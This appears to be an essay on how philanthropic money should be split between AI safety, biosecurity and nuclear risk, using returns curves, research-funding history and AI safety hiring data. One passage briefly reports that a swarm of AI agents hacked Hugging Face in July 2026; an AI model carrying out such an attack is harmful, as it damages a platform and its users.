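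For returns to hold steady, the product of importance and tractability must grow enough to offset the growth in funding. Technical safety giving grew 3.4 times between 2024 and 2025, so the product would have had to grow 3.4 times on a logarithmic curve, or 1.8 times on a square-root curve. Coefficient Giving's wider AI portfolio will have grown about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, which requires a sixfold increase on the logarithmic curve or a 2.4-fold increase on the square-root curve. A 2.4-fold increase in two years seems plausible given how much AI has improved, but a sixfold increase is harder to believe without assuming that the stakes have risen greatly.

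*Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) describes one use for the new research. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the attack, including Redwood Research. Coefficient Giving had helped to start Redwood and had given it $36 million in November 2025. Redwood's role makes its early funding look well spent, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the next grant, because the expertise already existed.

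Returns at a given level of spending can also fall. In 2024, Berger found technical research increasingly fruitful but progress on policy disappointing. California's governor vetoed a major AI safety bill, and an organised lobby against safety regulation emerged. By October 2025, Coefficient Giving thought that advances in AI had made politicians and the public more receptive again. The political climate may therefore change the return on a dollar of policy work by more than a year of growth in spending does.

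Most of this testimony comes from one funder. Berger's admission deserves some weight because he was conceding a mistake, but it also supports the larger budget the organisation was then planning. He added that the results of the expansion remained to be seen.

### When research budgets grow too fast

In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) examines what happens when research funding grows faster than the number of researchers. Most research spending goes on salaries, and the number of scientists changes little in the short run, so when the American government spends more on research, much of the money raises the pay of existing researchers. Goolsbee found the effect especially strong for physicists and aeronautical engineers, whose work is related to defence. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research funding achieves may be 30–50%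 too high, which would make the true effect 67–77% of the estimate.

The size of the problem depends on how many people higher pay attracts. Suppose that a 1% rise in pay brings in 0.5% more researchers. Doubling the salary budget then raises pay by 59% and the number of researchers by only 26%. If higher pay attracted nobody, doubling the budget would just double salaries. Goolsbee also found that when some programmes receive more money, private employers outside them have to pay more for the same scientists, so they do less research.

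The United States doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), its main funder of medical research, from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003, a 66% increase after adjusting for the rising price of research. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, found little clear sign of a matching rise in output. American laboratories published more biomedical papers each year, but the number grew no faster than before. They also cite a study that compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with those who narrowly missed one, and found that winning had only a small effect on how much they published. Some of those who missed out may have found money elsewhere, in which case the comparison would understate the effect of research funding.

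Freeman and Van Reenen caution that nobody knows what would have happened without the doubling, and that a count of papers can miss an improvement in their quality. Most scientists believed the doubling had sped up discovery.

Some of the money went to more and larger grants. Between 1997 and 2003, the number of new research grants rose by 30%, from 3,476 to 4,526, and their average value rose by 59%, from about $217,000 to $345,000, partly because of inflation. Laboratories hired many more postdoctoral researchers, but the number of scientists leading laboratories barely changed.

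Freeman and Van Reenen argue that the cost of expansion rises more than proportionately with its speed. If the disruption from opening laboratories grows with the square of the number opened in a year, opening five in one year causes 25 units of disruption, while opening one a year for five years causes five. A surge also causes trouble when it ends. Congress held the NIH budget almost flat after 2003, and by 2007 the budget's real value had fallen by about 11%. Researchers kept applying, so the success rate for new proposals dropped from 24% in 2003 to 16% in 2006. *Be Careful What You Wish For*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, explains that much of the harm fell on young people who had trained during the boom.

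### Signs of the same problems in AI safety

High pay is the clearest warning that returns in AI safety may have fallen. MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, puts starting pay for technical safety research at some employers on the order of $1 million a year, including shares. Coefficient Giving competes for grantmakers with AI companies where some candidates could earn millions, and it was considering changes to its own pay. Its grantees are allowed to budget for higher salaries. Berger told Smith that governments' AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. When a nonprofit pays more to hire a researcher from one of these institutes, the field gains only the difference between what the researcher achieves in the two jobs.

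If the earlier estimates of total giving and field size are right, philanthropic giving per full-time AI safety worker will have risen from about $520,000 in 2025 to $1.3 million in 2026. Pay can't account for most of that rise, because many of these workers get their salaries from companies or governments, grants often cover several years, and experiments on large models need expensive computing. Still, a field whose philanthropic funding more than triples while its workforce grows by about a quarter is exposed to the problem Goolsbee described.

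Other evidence is more encouraging. Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity with a three-year grant of $68 million, which is at least 2.7 times as much per year as Coefficient Giving gave it over the previous four years. Epoch therefore expects the money to buy capacity rather than mainly higher pay. The supply of researchers is also growing. MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, started with five fellows and now takes around 100 at a time. It reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. But people with enough experience to lead or judge a project are in short supply, and a training programme can't produce them in a few months. NIH had a similar imbalance, gaining many junior researchers but hardly any leaders.

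The field has already been through one small surge and collapse. Some people left their jobs to start AI safety projects when the Future Fund was giving generously, then lost that funding in late 2022. Today's growth depends partly on the value of technology shares, so it could also end abruptly.

Freeman and Van Reenen's advice to expand gradually is harder to follow in AI safety. They had in mind a permanent increase in research, which a country can phase in slowly. If transformative AI may arrive within a few years, a slow expansion could finish after the work has lost most of its value. Coefficient Giving argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, and so can do more with money now than with the same amount in two years. That is a good reason to accept some waste, but a funder who does so should expect a lower return per dollar.

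### Neglected work within AI

The value of an extra dollar varies widely across AI safety. Coefficient Giving says it can typically advise donors on grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grant of Good Ventures, which supplies most of its money. Some of these grants go to projects that Good Ventures chooses not to support, including some conservative policy groups. Others go to organisations that need a wider range of donors, such as European policy groups that benefit from having recognisably European funders. New donors may also notice opportunities that the largest funder has missed.

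Matching explains part of the claimed advantage. Some grantees want only a minority of their money to come from Good Ventures, so each dollar from another donor lets Good Ventures add about a dollar of its own. But Good Ventures could have spent that dollar elsewhere. If the grantee does v times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grant, an outside gift of $1 does as much good on net as 2v − 1 dollars of marginal grants. When v is 1, matching adds nothing. Reaching two to five times the marginal grant through matching alone requires a v between 1.5 and 3, so the claim still depends on finding grantees better than the marginal one.

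Coefficient Giving gave no calculation for its estimate, which appeared in an article asking donors to contribute. 80,000 Hours' *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* made a similar claim at the end of 2024. In it, Benjamin Todd guessed that organisations outside Good Ventures' scope could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money. He estimated that in one grant round these organisations had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times higher than others did. His range overlaps with Coefficient Giving's, but both rest on informed judgement rather than measured results.

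Political advocacy is the clearest gap. American private foundations can't contribute to election campaigns and face tight limits on supporting lobbying, whereas individuals can do both. So a field funded mostly by foundations will tend to have plenty of money for research and much less for politics. Some political gifts are still large, such as Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action. The returns to political spending are also unusually uncertain, because opponents can respond by spending more, and because an extra $1 million may do a great deal in a close contest but nothing in one already lost.

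MacAskill's case for choosing a career in the neglected questions about AI rests on their importance as well as their neglect. He thinks the questions AI raises beyond technical alignment and biorisk are, taken together, at least as important as those two. Besides the areas mentioned earlier, his list includes the character companies give to AI systems, persuasion by AI, and AI-enabled coups. Training programmes and high salaries draw people into technical safety, while many of these areas have almost no route into them.

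MacAskill acknowledges two limits to his argument. First, people who think an AI takeover is very likely may care about little except preventing it, and they would find the argument weak. Second, the neglected areas have few organisations and can't absorb many people yet. He expects that for a while some people will build organisations and work out what is worth doing, while most pursue other careers and prepare to switch later. This is another example of the missing-input problem, because the first few founders may be extremely valuable while the next hundred applicants find no jobs.

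Crowding in technical AI safety research lowers the return to more technical research. Before leaving AI altogether, this is a reason to consider advocacy, grantmaking or the questions on MacAskill's list, and then to compare the best of these with work on nuclear or biological risk. For a donor who can find AI projects two to five times better than the marginal one, the advantage in importance and tractability that AI safety needs over nuclear work falls from about 60 times to between 12 and 30 times if only philanthropic spending counts. If a tenth of government spending on nuclear risk also counts, it falls from about five times to between one and 2.5 times.

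The donor should search just as carefully for good nuclear projects, however. MacArthur's departure left some without money, and a gift to the best of them may also do several times more good than the average nuclear grant. 80,000 Hours says Coefficient Giving has no nuclear programme because such work is less cost-effective on average, but Todd added that he would not be surprised to find some good opportunities in the field.

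## What split between AI and other risks do the returns curves imply?

A fund has divided its money as well as it can when moving a dollar from one field to another would do no extra good. If the last dollar in biosecurity does more good than the last dollar in AI safety, the fund should shift money to biosecurity. As it does so, the marginal return falls in biosecurity and rises in AI safety, and the fund should stop when the two are equal. Using this rule and a returns curve, a fund can work out how to split its money from its judgement of how serious and tractable each risk is.

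On an isoelastic curve, a field with spending R has a marginal return of w × R^(−η). The weight w combines importance and tractability, and it measures how much good an extra dollar would do if every field had the same budget. Setting the marginal returns of two fields equal gives

w₁ × R₁^(−η) = w₂ × R₂^(−η), so R₁ ÷ R₂ = (w₁ ÷ w₂)^(1/η)

With logarithmic returns (η = 1), money should be split in proportion to weight. A field with three times the weight gets three times the money, because that brings its marginal return down to the other field's. When returns diminish more slowly, the heavier field can absorb much more money before the marginal returns are equal, so the best split is more lopsided. With square-root returns (η = 0.5), the ratio of spending is the square of the ratio of weights, and with η = 0.375 it is the ratio of weights raised to the power 2.67.

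### AI and biosecurity

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These are one person's judgements, used here as illustrative weights. We also assume that the fields are equally tractable, so that adding the same sum to budgets of the same size removes the same fraction of each risk. AI safety then has three times the weight of biosecurity and 100 times that of nuclear work.

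In 2025, Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to AI safety and $65 million to biosecurity, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. The table divides the same $416 million according to each curve.

| Returns curve | Best ratio of AI to biosecurity | AI safety | Biosecurity | Good done by an extra AI dollar, compared with an extra biosecurity dollar, at the actual split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (η = 1) | 3 to 1 | $312 million | $104 million | 0.56 times |
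| Square root (η = 0.5) | 9 to 1 | $374 million | $42 million | 1.3 times |
| η = 0.375 | 19 to 1 | $395 million | $21 million | 1.6 times |

Biosecurity looks underfunded if returns are logarithmic, and AI safety looks underfunded if they follow either of the other curves. The actual split would be optimal if η were about 0.65. Nobody has measured η for either field well enough to say whether it is above or below 0.65, so people who agree on every risk estimate can still disagree about where the next dollar should go.

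A large fund loses less from choosing the wrong curve than the table might suggest. If returns are logarithmic (η = 1), moving from the actual split to the best one would do as much good as adding about $12 million, or 3%, to the budget. If η is 0.375, the best split lies in the opposite direction, and reaching it would be worth about $11 million. Near the best split, a dollar does almost as much good in either field, so moving a few million changes little. A small donor choosing where to send $1 million has proportionally more at stake, because the better field does 1.6 to 1.8 times as much good under these two curves.

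### Why one funder's ratio is not the world's

The marginal return depends on how much all funders together spend on the same work. A funder that wants to do the most good should therefore look at total spending in each field and support the underfunded ones, so its own split can differ greatly from the best overall split.

In 2025, philanthropists other than Coefficient Giving gave about $160 million to AI safety. Suppose that other sources supplied $100 million of relevant spending in biosecurity, which is 1% of the upper estimate for all spending on the worst pandemics. With Coefficient Giving's grants included, the two fields would have had $676 million, and a 3 to 1 split would have given AI safety $507 million and biosecurity $169 million. To reach those totals, Coefficient Giving would have had to provide $347 million and $69 million, a ratio of 5 to 1, which is almost exactly what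 it did. So a split that looks too generous to AI safety when Coefficient Giving is considered alone can be right once other funding is included.

However, this result is sensitive to the $100 million figure for other funders' biosecurity spending. If nobody else had funded relevant biosecurity work, Coefficient Giving's best ratio would have been 1.9-to-1. If others had supplied $200 million, it should have given everything to AI safety. Counting the roughly $225 million that safety staff at AI companies and public bodies might cost lowers the best ratio from 5-to-1 to 2.3-to-1.

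### Adding nuclear risk

With Ord's estimates and equal tractability, the rule would divide the $2.13 billion that philanthropists are giving to the three fields in 2026 as follows. The biosecurity figure covers only donors who focus on catastrophes.

| Field | Actual giving, 2026 | Logarithmic | Square root | η = 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $1.85 billion | $1.59 billion | $1.92 billion | $2.02 billion |
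| Biosecurity | $250 million | $530 million | $210 million | $110 million |
| Nuclear risk | $30 million | $16 million | $190,000 | $9,400 |

Nuclear work would get less money than it does now under all three curves. Even with logarithmic returns, which favour small fields the most, an extra dollar for AI safety does 1.7 times as much good as an extra dollar for nuclear work, because AI has 100 times the weight and only about 60 times the money. On these weights, biosecurity has a stronger case than nuclear work for having been neglected in the rush into AI.

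The $9,400 is an absurd budget for a field, which casts doubt on the formula. Open Philanthropy chose the exponent of 0.375 to describe global health programmes, not to compare risks that differ a hundredfold. When risks differ that much, a small error in η changes the answer enormously. A nuclear field with $9,400 a year would also have no organisations, experts or grant applicants, so its marginal return would not follow a smooth curve.

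Counting government money further weakens the case for nuclear work. If a tenth of that money does the same work as philanthropy, as assumed earlier, an extra AI dollar does about 22 times as much good as an extra nuclear dollar with logarithmic returns, and about 56 times as much with η = 0.375. But some philanthropic work may become more valuable as governments spend more, because a group that persuades officials to use their budget better can achieve more when the budget is larger.

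### Where the answer flips

The next table shows how large each other risk would have to be for an extra dollar to do as much good there as in AI safety, with AI risk kept at 1 in 10. The pandemic column uses Coefficient Giving's 2025 split, and the nuclear columns use the 2026 totals.

| Returns curve | Engineered pandemics | Nuclear war, philanthropy only | Nuclear war, with a tenth of government spending |
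|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 in 54 | 1 in 600 | 1 in 46 |
| Square root | 1 in 23 | 1 in 77 | 1 in 22 |
| η = 0.375 | 1 in 19 | 1 in 46 | 1 in 18 |
| Ord's estimate | 1 in 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Someone who thinks a risk is higher than its threshold in the table should prefer work on that risk to AI safety. Ord's estimate for pandemics lies between the thresholds for logarithmic and square-root returns, so the choice between pandemic work and AI safety depends on which curve is used. His estimate for nuclear war is below every threshold, though not far below the lowest, 1 in 600.

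If pandemic risk is 1 in 30, AI safety is the underfunded field on the logarithmic curve only if AI risk is above 18%. With η = 0.375, the threshold drops to 6.3%.

Differences in tractability have the same effect as differences in risk. With logarithmic returns, Coefficient Giving's 2025 split would be right if AI safety were 1.8 times as tractable as biosecurity, meaning that the same effort removed 1.8 times as large a fraction of the risk. With η = 0.375, it would be right if biosecurity were 1.6 times as tractable as AI safety. Both ratios are well within the range of reasonable disagreement. Nuclear work would have to be 1.7 times as tractable as AI safety in the most favourable case and 56 times in the least favourable one.

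If each of Ord's estimates could be three times too high or too low, the ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk could be anywhere from 1:3 to 27:1. On every curve, biosecurity would be the better choice at the low end of that range and AI safety at the high end. The estimates therefore add at least as much uncertainty as the exponent does.

The weights also depend on what a person counts as a loss. Ord's estimates cover only existential catastrophes, and a nuclear war could kill a billion people without being one. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 1 in 10 chance of such a war this century, and that a donor cares only about deaths among people alive then. If an AI catastrophe is as likely and would kill everyone, it has about eight times the weight of the war, rather than the 100 times implied by Ord's estimates. AI safety has about 60 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear work,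 so an extra dollar would do far more good in nuclear work if returns are logarithmic and only philanthropy is counted. With η = 0.375, it would still do more in AI safety.

A more speculative argument, by contrast, favours a larger share for AI safety. Some people who give great weight to the far future think that alien civilisations would eventually settle most of the space that humanity could have settled. If those civilisations created about as much value as humans would, human extinction would destroy less value than it seems to. But an AI with bad aims that spread through space would still take the resources there. One calculation based on this argument cuts the value of preventing extinction by 75%, though it relies on guesses about civilisations nobody has observed. With that cut, if all AI risk came from AI that would spread through space, the ratio of AI risk to pandemic risk would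 rise from 3 to 12, and AI safety would deserve at least 12 times as much money as biosecurity on all three curves.

### How large a lead survives a sixfold rise?

If a field's spending rises sixfold, as Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments have since 2024, the marginal return falls by a factor of 6 with logarithmic returns but only about 2 with η = 0.375. If nothing else changed, an extra dollar would still do more good in AI safety than elsewhere only if it did more than six times as much good there before the rise, or more than about twice as much with η = 0.375.

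On Ord's estimates, AI safety had no such lead over biosecurity. At Coefficient Giving's 2024 split of 5.6 to 1, an extra AI dollar did about half as much good as an extra biosecurity dollar with logarithmic returns, and 1.6 times as much with η = 0.375. If biosecurity grants had stayed at $30 million while AI commitments rose to $1 billion, the ratio would have reached 33 to 1. That is higher than even the 19 to 1 split that is best with η = 0.375, so AI safety would have been overfunded relative to biosecurity on every curve in the table.

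But biosecurity grants grew about as fast, so the comparison within Coefficient Giving's budget has changed little. The growth in AI safety funding matters much more in a comparison with a field that has shrunk. If nuclear funding fell from $47 million to $32 million while AI safety funding grew sixfold, an extra dollar for AI safety would have needed to be nearly nine times as valuable beforehand to still match one for nuclear work with logarithmic returns, or 2.3 times with η = 0.375. Ord's weights implied that it was about five times as valuable in 2025, when AI safety had roughly 19 times as much philanthropic money as nuclear work. With logarithmic returns, another sixfold rise in AI safety funding would erase that lead.

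### Do the risks differ too much for crowding to matter?

Some people think that a factor of six, or even 60, is trivial compared with the differences between the risks. One calculation, made when AI safety had about $114 million a year, put the near-term yearly risk of extinction from AI at 1.7 million times the risk from nuclear war. Nuclear work also had about 35 times as much money as AI safety, so AI had 60 million times as much extinction risk per dollar. AI safety funding has since grown to about $2 billion. With logarithmic returns, that growth would reduce AI safety's advantage to a factor of a little over 3 million, which no plausible inflow of money could eliminate.

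A ratio this large depends on being very sure that nuclear war could not cause extinction. If AI risk is 1 in 10, a ratio of 1.7 million puts nuclear risk at 1 in 17 million. Nobody has the evidence to justify that much confidence, since the risk depends on how the climate, agriculture and governments would behave after a war unlike any in history. Someone who gives Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 a 1% chance of being right must put the average risk at 1 in 100,000 or higher, which cuts the ratio to at most 10,000. Giving Ord's figure a 10% chance cuts it to at most 1,000.

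This reply rules out a ratio in the millions, but a ratio of 1,000 is still much larger than the 60 at which AI safety and nuclear work would be level on philanthropic spending alone, so the comparison still favors AI safety. With equal tractability, it favors nuclear work only if a person's average estimate of nuclear risk is above 1 in 600, or if the person cares about more than extinction. The calculation leaves out, for example, wars that would cause a permanent collapse without killing everyone. The objection has much less force in biosecurity, because Ord's estimates differ by a factor of three and crowding can easily outweigh that.

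### How much should society spend in total?

All the splits above take the total as fixed. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, lets it vary, by comparing the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe with the loss from consuming less. In his model, a single risk of extinction arrives at the end of a decade, and people choose what share s of their income to spend on reducing it. The best share satisfies

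s ÷ (1 − s) = E × δ × V

E is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk that remains, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 years of consumption per person. With cautious values of 0.01 for E and 1% for δ, the equation implies that people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

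The full model gives much larger figures. Jones's baseline assumes that the risk is 1%, that half of it can't be removed at any level of spending, and that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the rest. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. This counts only people alive now. Giving weight to a future population as large as the present one raises the best level of spending to 29.5% of GDP.

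Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1%, but it was zero in a third of the runs, mostly those in which the risk was small or money did little to reduce it. The average is therefore a poor description of both the many runs in which a country should spend enormous sums and the many in which it should spend nothing.

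One per cent of American GDP is nearly $300 billion, more than 150 times what philanthropists are giving to AI safety in 2026. If Jones is even roughly right, AI safety can be overfunded relative to biosecurity and still be badly underfunded relative to everything else people buy. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with no special concern for the far future, justifies much more government spending to reduce the risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

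Jones uses an exponential returns curve, on which each extra dollar removes the same fraction of the remaining removable risk. Over a few billion dollars, this curve is almost a straight line. On his baseline, raising AI safety spending from $168 million to $1 billion a year lowers the marginal return by only about 0.02%. If that were true, neglectedness would hardly matter, and donors should give everything to the field with the greatest weight. But the shape of Jones's curve comes from a guess about what a year's GDP would achieve, so it isn't evidence about how quickly a small research field runs out of good projects.

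### Why catastrophes cannot always be valued separately

Jones notes that his framework could apply to other existential risks. Suppose a country faces a pandemic risk a third as large as the AI risk, with everything else at his baseline. If the pandemic were the only danger, the country should spend about 3.8% of GDP on it. But if the country already spends 15.8% of GDP on AI risk, people have less left to consume, so giving up each further dollar hurts them more. The best amount to spend on pandemics then falls to zero, although the first dollar is almost worth spending.

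*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) studies this interaction in general. In its simplest example, two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society prevents them. Society would give up at most 40% of its consumption to prevent either one alone, and at most 60% to prevent both. If preventing each costs 35%, both projects pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, yet society does best by preventing just one. After paying for the first, it would give up at most 33% of its remaining consumption to prevent the second, which would cost 35%.

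Their rule is that benefits add up while costs multiply. Let B be the benefit of preventing a catastrophe and K the cost, both measured by their effect on people's welfare rather than in dollars. Society should choose the set of projects that makes

(1 + sum of the Bs) ÷ (product of the (1 + K)s)

as large as possible. Once society has decided to prevent catastrophe 1, catastrophe 2 is worth preventing only if B₂ ÷ K₂ is greater than 1 + B₁. The more valuable the first project is, the harder it becomes to justify the second.

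Choosing the best project first and then the next best can also miss the best combination. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, the first of three catastrophes has a benefit (B) of 1 and a cost (K) of 0.5, while the other two each have a B of 0.6 and a K of 0.25. Preventing only the first gives a score of 1.33, and preventing all three gives 1.37. The highest score, 1.41, comes from preventing the other two but not the first, even though the first looked most urgent.

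Martin and Pindyck applied the rule to seven dangers, using what they call rough numbers. They put the cost of preventing bioterrorism at 3% of consumption. With moderate aversion to risk, people would pay 4.7% to prevent it, and it belongs in the best set along with nuclear terrorism, a major virus, floods and storms. With greater aversion to risk, people would pay 7.9%, but bioterrorism drops out of the best set because preventing a climate catastrophe has become much more valuable. (Martin and Pindyck also use η for aversion to risk, which has nothing to do with the η of a returns curve.)

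Their list does not include AI, and their catastrophes reduce consumption and can recur, whereas extinction happens only once. In their model, the threat of other catastrophes makes each one more worth preventing, because people expect to be poorer and so would feel another loss more. A threat of extinction has the opposite effect, since preventing a pandemic achieves less if AI is likely to kill everyone anyway. At Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 risk from AI, this lowers the value of biosecurity by only about 10%, and halving the AI risk would raise it by about 6%.

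For philanthropists, the interaction through consumption is negligible. Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a few projects that are small compared with the economy, and the $2.13 billion that donors give to the three fields is less than 0.01% of American GDP. A government could not set its biosecurity budget separately if it spent several per cent of GDP on AI risk, as Jones recommends, or if its policies reduced several risks together. Martin and Pindyck suggest treating nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism as a single catastrophe if the same measures would prevent both, and similar reasoning applies to stopping people from using AI to design pathogens.

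### The value of the last dollar

A fund that can save money also has to compare spending now with spending later. Ajeya Cotra described Open Philanthropy's approach in a 2021 80,000 Hours interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be*. If returns diminish, the last dollar a fund gives away should be its least valuable. Spending a dollar today means going without that last dollar, so each year the fund should pay for everything it can find that would do more good per dollar than the last dollar would, and save the rest.

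Cotra thought that AI was probably a bigger problem than pandemics, but that Open Philanthropy's final dollar on AI would probably be less cost-effective than what it could do in biosecurity. Open Philanthropy funded both for this reason. She added that diminishing returns would not lead someone focused on the far future to switch to helping people alive today. If the future is many orders of magnitude larger than the present, even a small chance of protecting it looks better, and so does saving the money until an opportunity appears. Equalising marginal returns works between AI safety and biosecurity because both serve the same aim.

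To estimate the value of its last dollar, Open Philanthropy looked for something that could absorb a great deal of money at a roughly constant return, as cash transfers to very poor people can in global health. It chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens, including vaccines that work against whole families of viruses and tools for identifying a virus on the spot. Cotra's team assumed that the world would eventually develop a rapid response and that funding would bring it forward, say from 2041 to 2040, averting part of one year's existential risk from pandemics. They estimated the cost at about $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point of existential risk averted.

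Open Philanthropy meant this as a floor that it hoped to beat. It based the floor on biosecurity partly because biotechnology is expensive enough to absorb large sums, whereas the AI safety field was so small that Open Philanthropy wasn't sure it could find enough to fund. Five years later, it is on course to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in a single year. At $200 trillion per world saved, that money beats the floor if it lowers existential risk by more than 0.0005 percentage points, or 1/20,000 of Ord's 10%. Clearing such a low bar can justify spending on AI safety rather than saving the money for that biosecurity research, but it can't show that AI grants beat the best biosecurity projects available now.

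Cotra expected the best opportunities in AI to come roughly five or ten years before AI transformed the world. Earlier work might prove irrelevant, and later the field might have so much money that each dollar would achieve less. Her median date for transformative AI was then about 2055, which would have put the heaviest spending in the late 2040s. Coefficient Giving's spending surge has come about twenty years ahead of that schedule. If transformative AI is now only a few years away, the surge fits Cotra's plan, and waiting until the field has less funding would mean missing the period when the money could do the most good.

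## Does AI safety have too many junior applicants while other fields have unfilled posts?

AI safety has far more junior applicants than places for them, yet some organisations leave posts open for months because they can't find anyone who meets their standard. Biosecurity also lacks people who can run projects, and a large funder is ready to fund them. Nuclear policy is more clearly short of money than of people. So a junior applicant who can't get into AI safety may not find an open post in another field.

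### The queue to enter AI safety

MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors, accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first took open applications. In summer 2025 it accepted 4.3% of those who began an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage. For summer 2026, *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of its admissions data, lists 2,203 applications and 126 offers (5.7%), with another 63 people on a waiting list. MATS had changed its admissions process by then, so the rates do not show whether getting in became easier or harder in 2026. Applicants interested in policy and strategy received offers less often (3.8%) than those interested in experimental research (6.4%), though many chose more than one subject.

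Applications to work in AI safety are growing faster than the field's workforce. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 878 completed applications for the seventh cohort and 2,210 for the tenth, in summer 2026. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd estimated that applications were rising by 40–70% a year and the number of people working in AI safety by about 25%. If applications rise by 50% a year and jobs by 25%, applications per job grow by 20% a year, or 73% in three years.

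MATS is one of many ways into AI safety. Anthropic alone has trained more than 200 fellows since early 2025. A fieldbuilder who reviewed AI safety's hiring needs in April 2026 expected research fellowships to produce 2,000–2,500 graduates that year, more than the roughly 1,400 people working full-time in the field. If the field grows by 25% a year, it will add about 350 jobs in the first year, or one for every six or seven graduates. The true number of graduates per job is probably lower, because the count of workers misses many people and some graduates go from one fellowship to another. Most former MATS fellows found work in AI safety, but MATS is prestigious, and graduates of less well-known programmes may find it harder to get jobs.

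### Few advertised jobs for beginners

AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 posts that eight organisations were advertising on 17 June 2026. Four of the posts (6%) were open to early-career applicants, while 32 (46%) had senior titles.

The figures come from the organisations' own hiring systems. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Method & limitations* (2026) counted a post as open to beginners if its title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or if the description asked for no more than two years' experience. Words such as "senior", "lead", "manager" and "director" marked a post as senior. Only 11 of the 69 posts gave a minimum number of years' experience, and the median minimum was four.

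The remaining 48% of posts fell into neither group. A post titled simply "research engineer" might go to a talented graduate, so 6% is better read as a minimum for the share open to beginners. The sample is also narrow. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *Coverage roster* (2026) shows that 51 of the posts came from three organisations (Goodfire, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research), and that Redwood Research and the governance institute GovAI were missing.

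Advertisements also give a poor picture of the demand for senior people. On its jobs board, 80,000 Hours found fewer posts for beginners and for senior people than for those in between. But its *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) explains that employers often say they would love to hire people with many years of experience and may not advertise those posts. The 46% may therefore understate the field's demand for senior staff.

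### How a field can be crowded and short of people at once

AI safety can have too many junior applicants and too few senior researchers at the same time, because the two groups do different work and juniors need seniors to supervise them. Suppose a senior researcher does 3 units of good a year and can supervise four juniors, each of whom does 1 unit with supervision and nothing without it. A laboratory with five senior researchers can then use 20 juniors and does 35 units of good a year. A 21st junior adds nothing, but a sixth senior researcher adds 7 units, 3 directly and 4 by supervising four more juniors.

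In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They reported that many organisations had money but too few senior people to train new staff, so they hired only people who needed little supervision. Employers trusted their own experience of working with a candidate, or a recommendation from a colleague whose judgement they knew, more than credentials, interviews or even publications. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage because nobody in the field has worked with them yet. For governance posts, the main shortage was of people who combined policy knowledge with direct experience of government. A few large organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers prevented them from hiring more people.

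Rapid growth makes the shortage worse. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling in size each year, and he believed one manager there had 18 people reporting to them. A team growing that fast needs recruits who can soon manage others. Kidd says hiring managers tell MATS that they have the money and a clear need to hire, but that applicants fall short of their standard.

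AI has raised that standard. Coding agents now build whole software features, and the people MATS interviewed found that experienced engineers use them far better than juniors do. Juniors often accept badly designed code that an experienced engineer would notice, and someone has to rewrite it later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, and more people who can choose good research questions, manage others and direct AI systems. Kidd sees one advantage for younger applicants, who have often used the newest tools more than people in established jobs.

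MATS chose whom to interview, spoke to fewer people about governance than about technical work, and reported impressions rather than counts. It also asked for donations at the end of its report. But MATS trains juniors and has little to gain from announcing that employers can't absorb them, which makes the finding more credible. Plenty of people are willing to supervise, but employers and programmes consider too few of them good at it. MATS accepted every would-be mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026.

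Employers may be causing part of the shortage. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or recruit for them. One organisation received 670 applications for one special projects post, and one hiring manager regularly saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready for the next stage. Even so, posts stayed open for months, and some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person.

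If strong candidates are already applying, faster decisions would help more than another thousand applications. However, the interviews are biased towards that conclusion, because most of the interviewees were outsiders who had struggled to get in, and many had come forward after reading an earlier article on the subject. Some employers had good reason to be cautious. One found that people with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in trial work, while a candidate whose background seemed less suitable did very well.

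### How much difference does one more applicant make?

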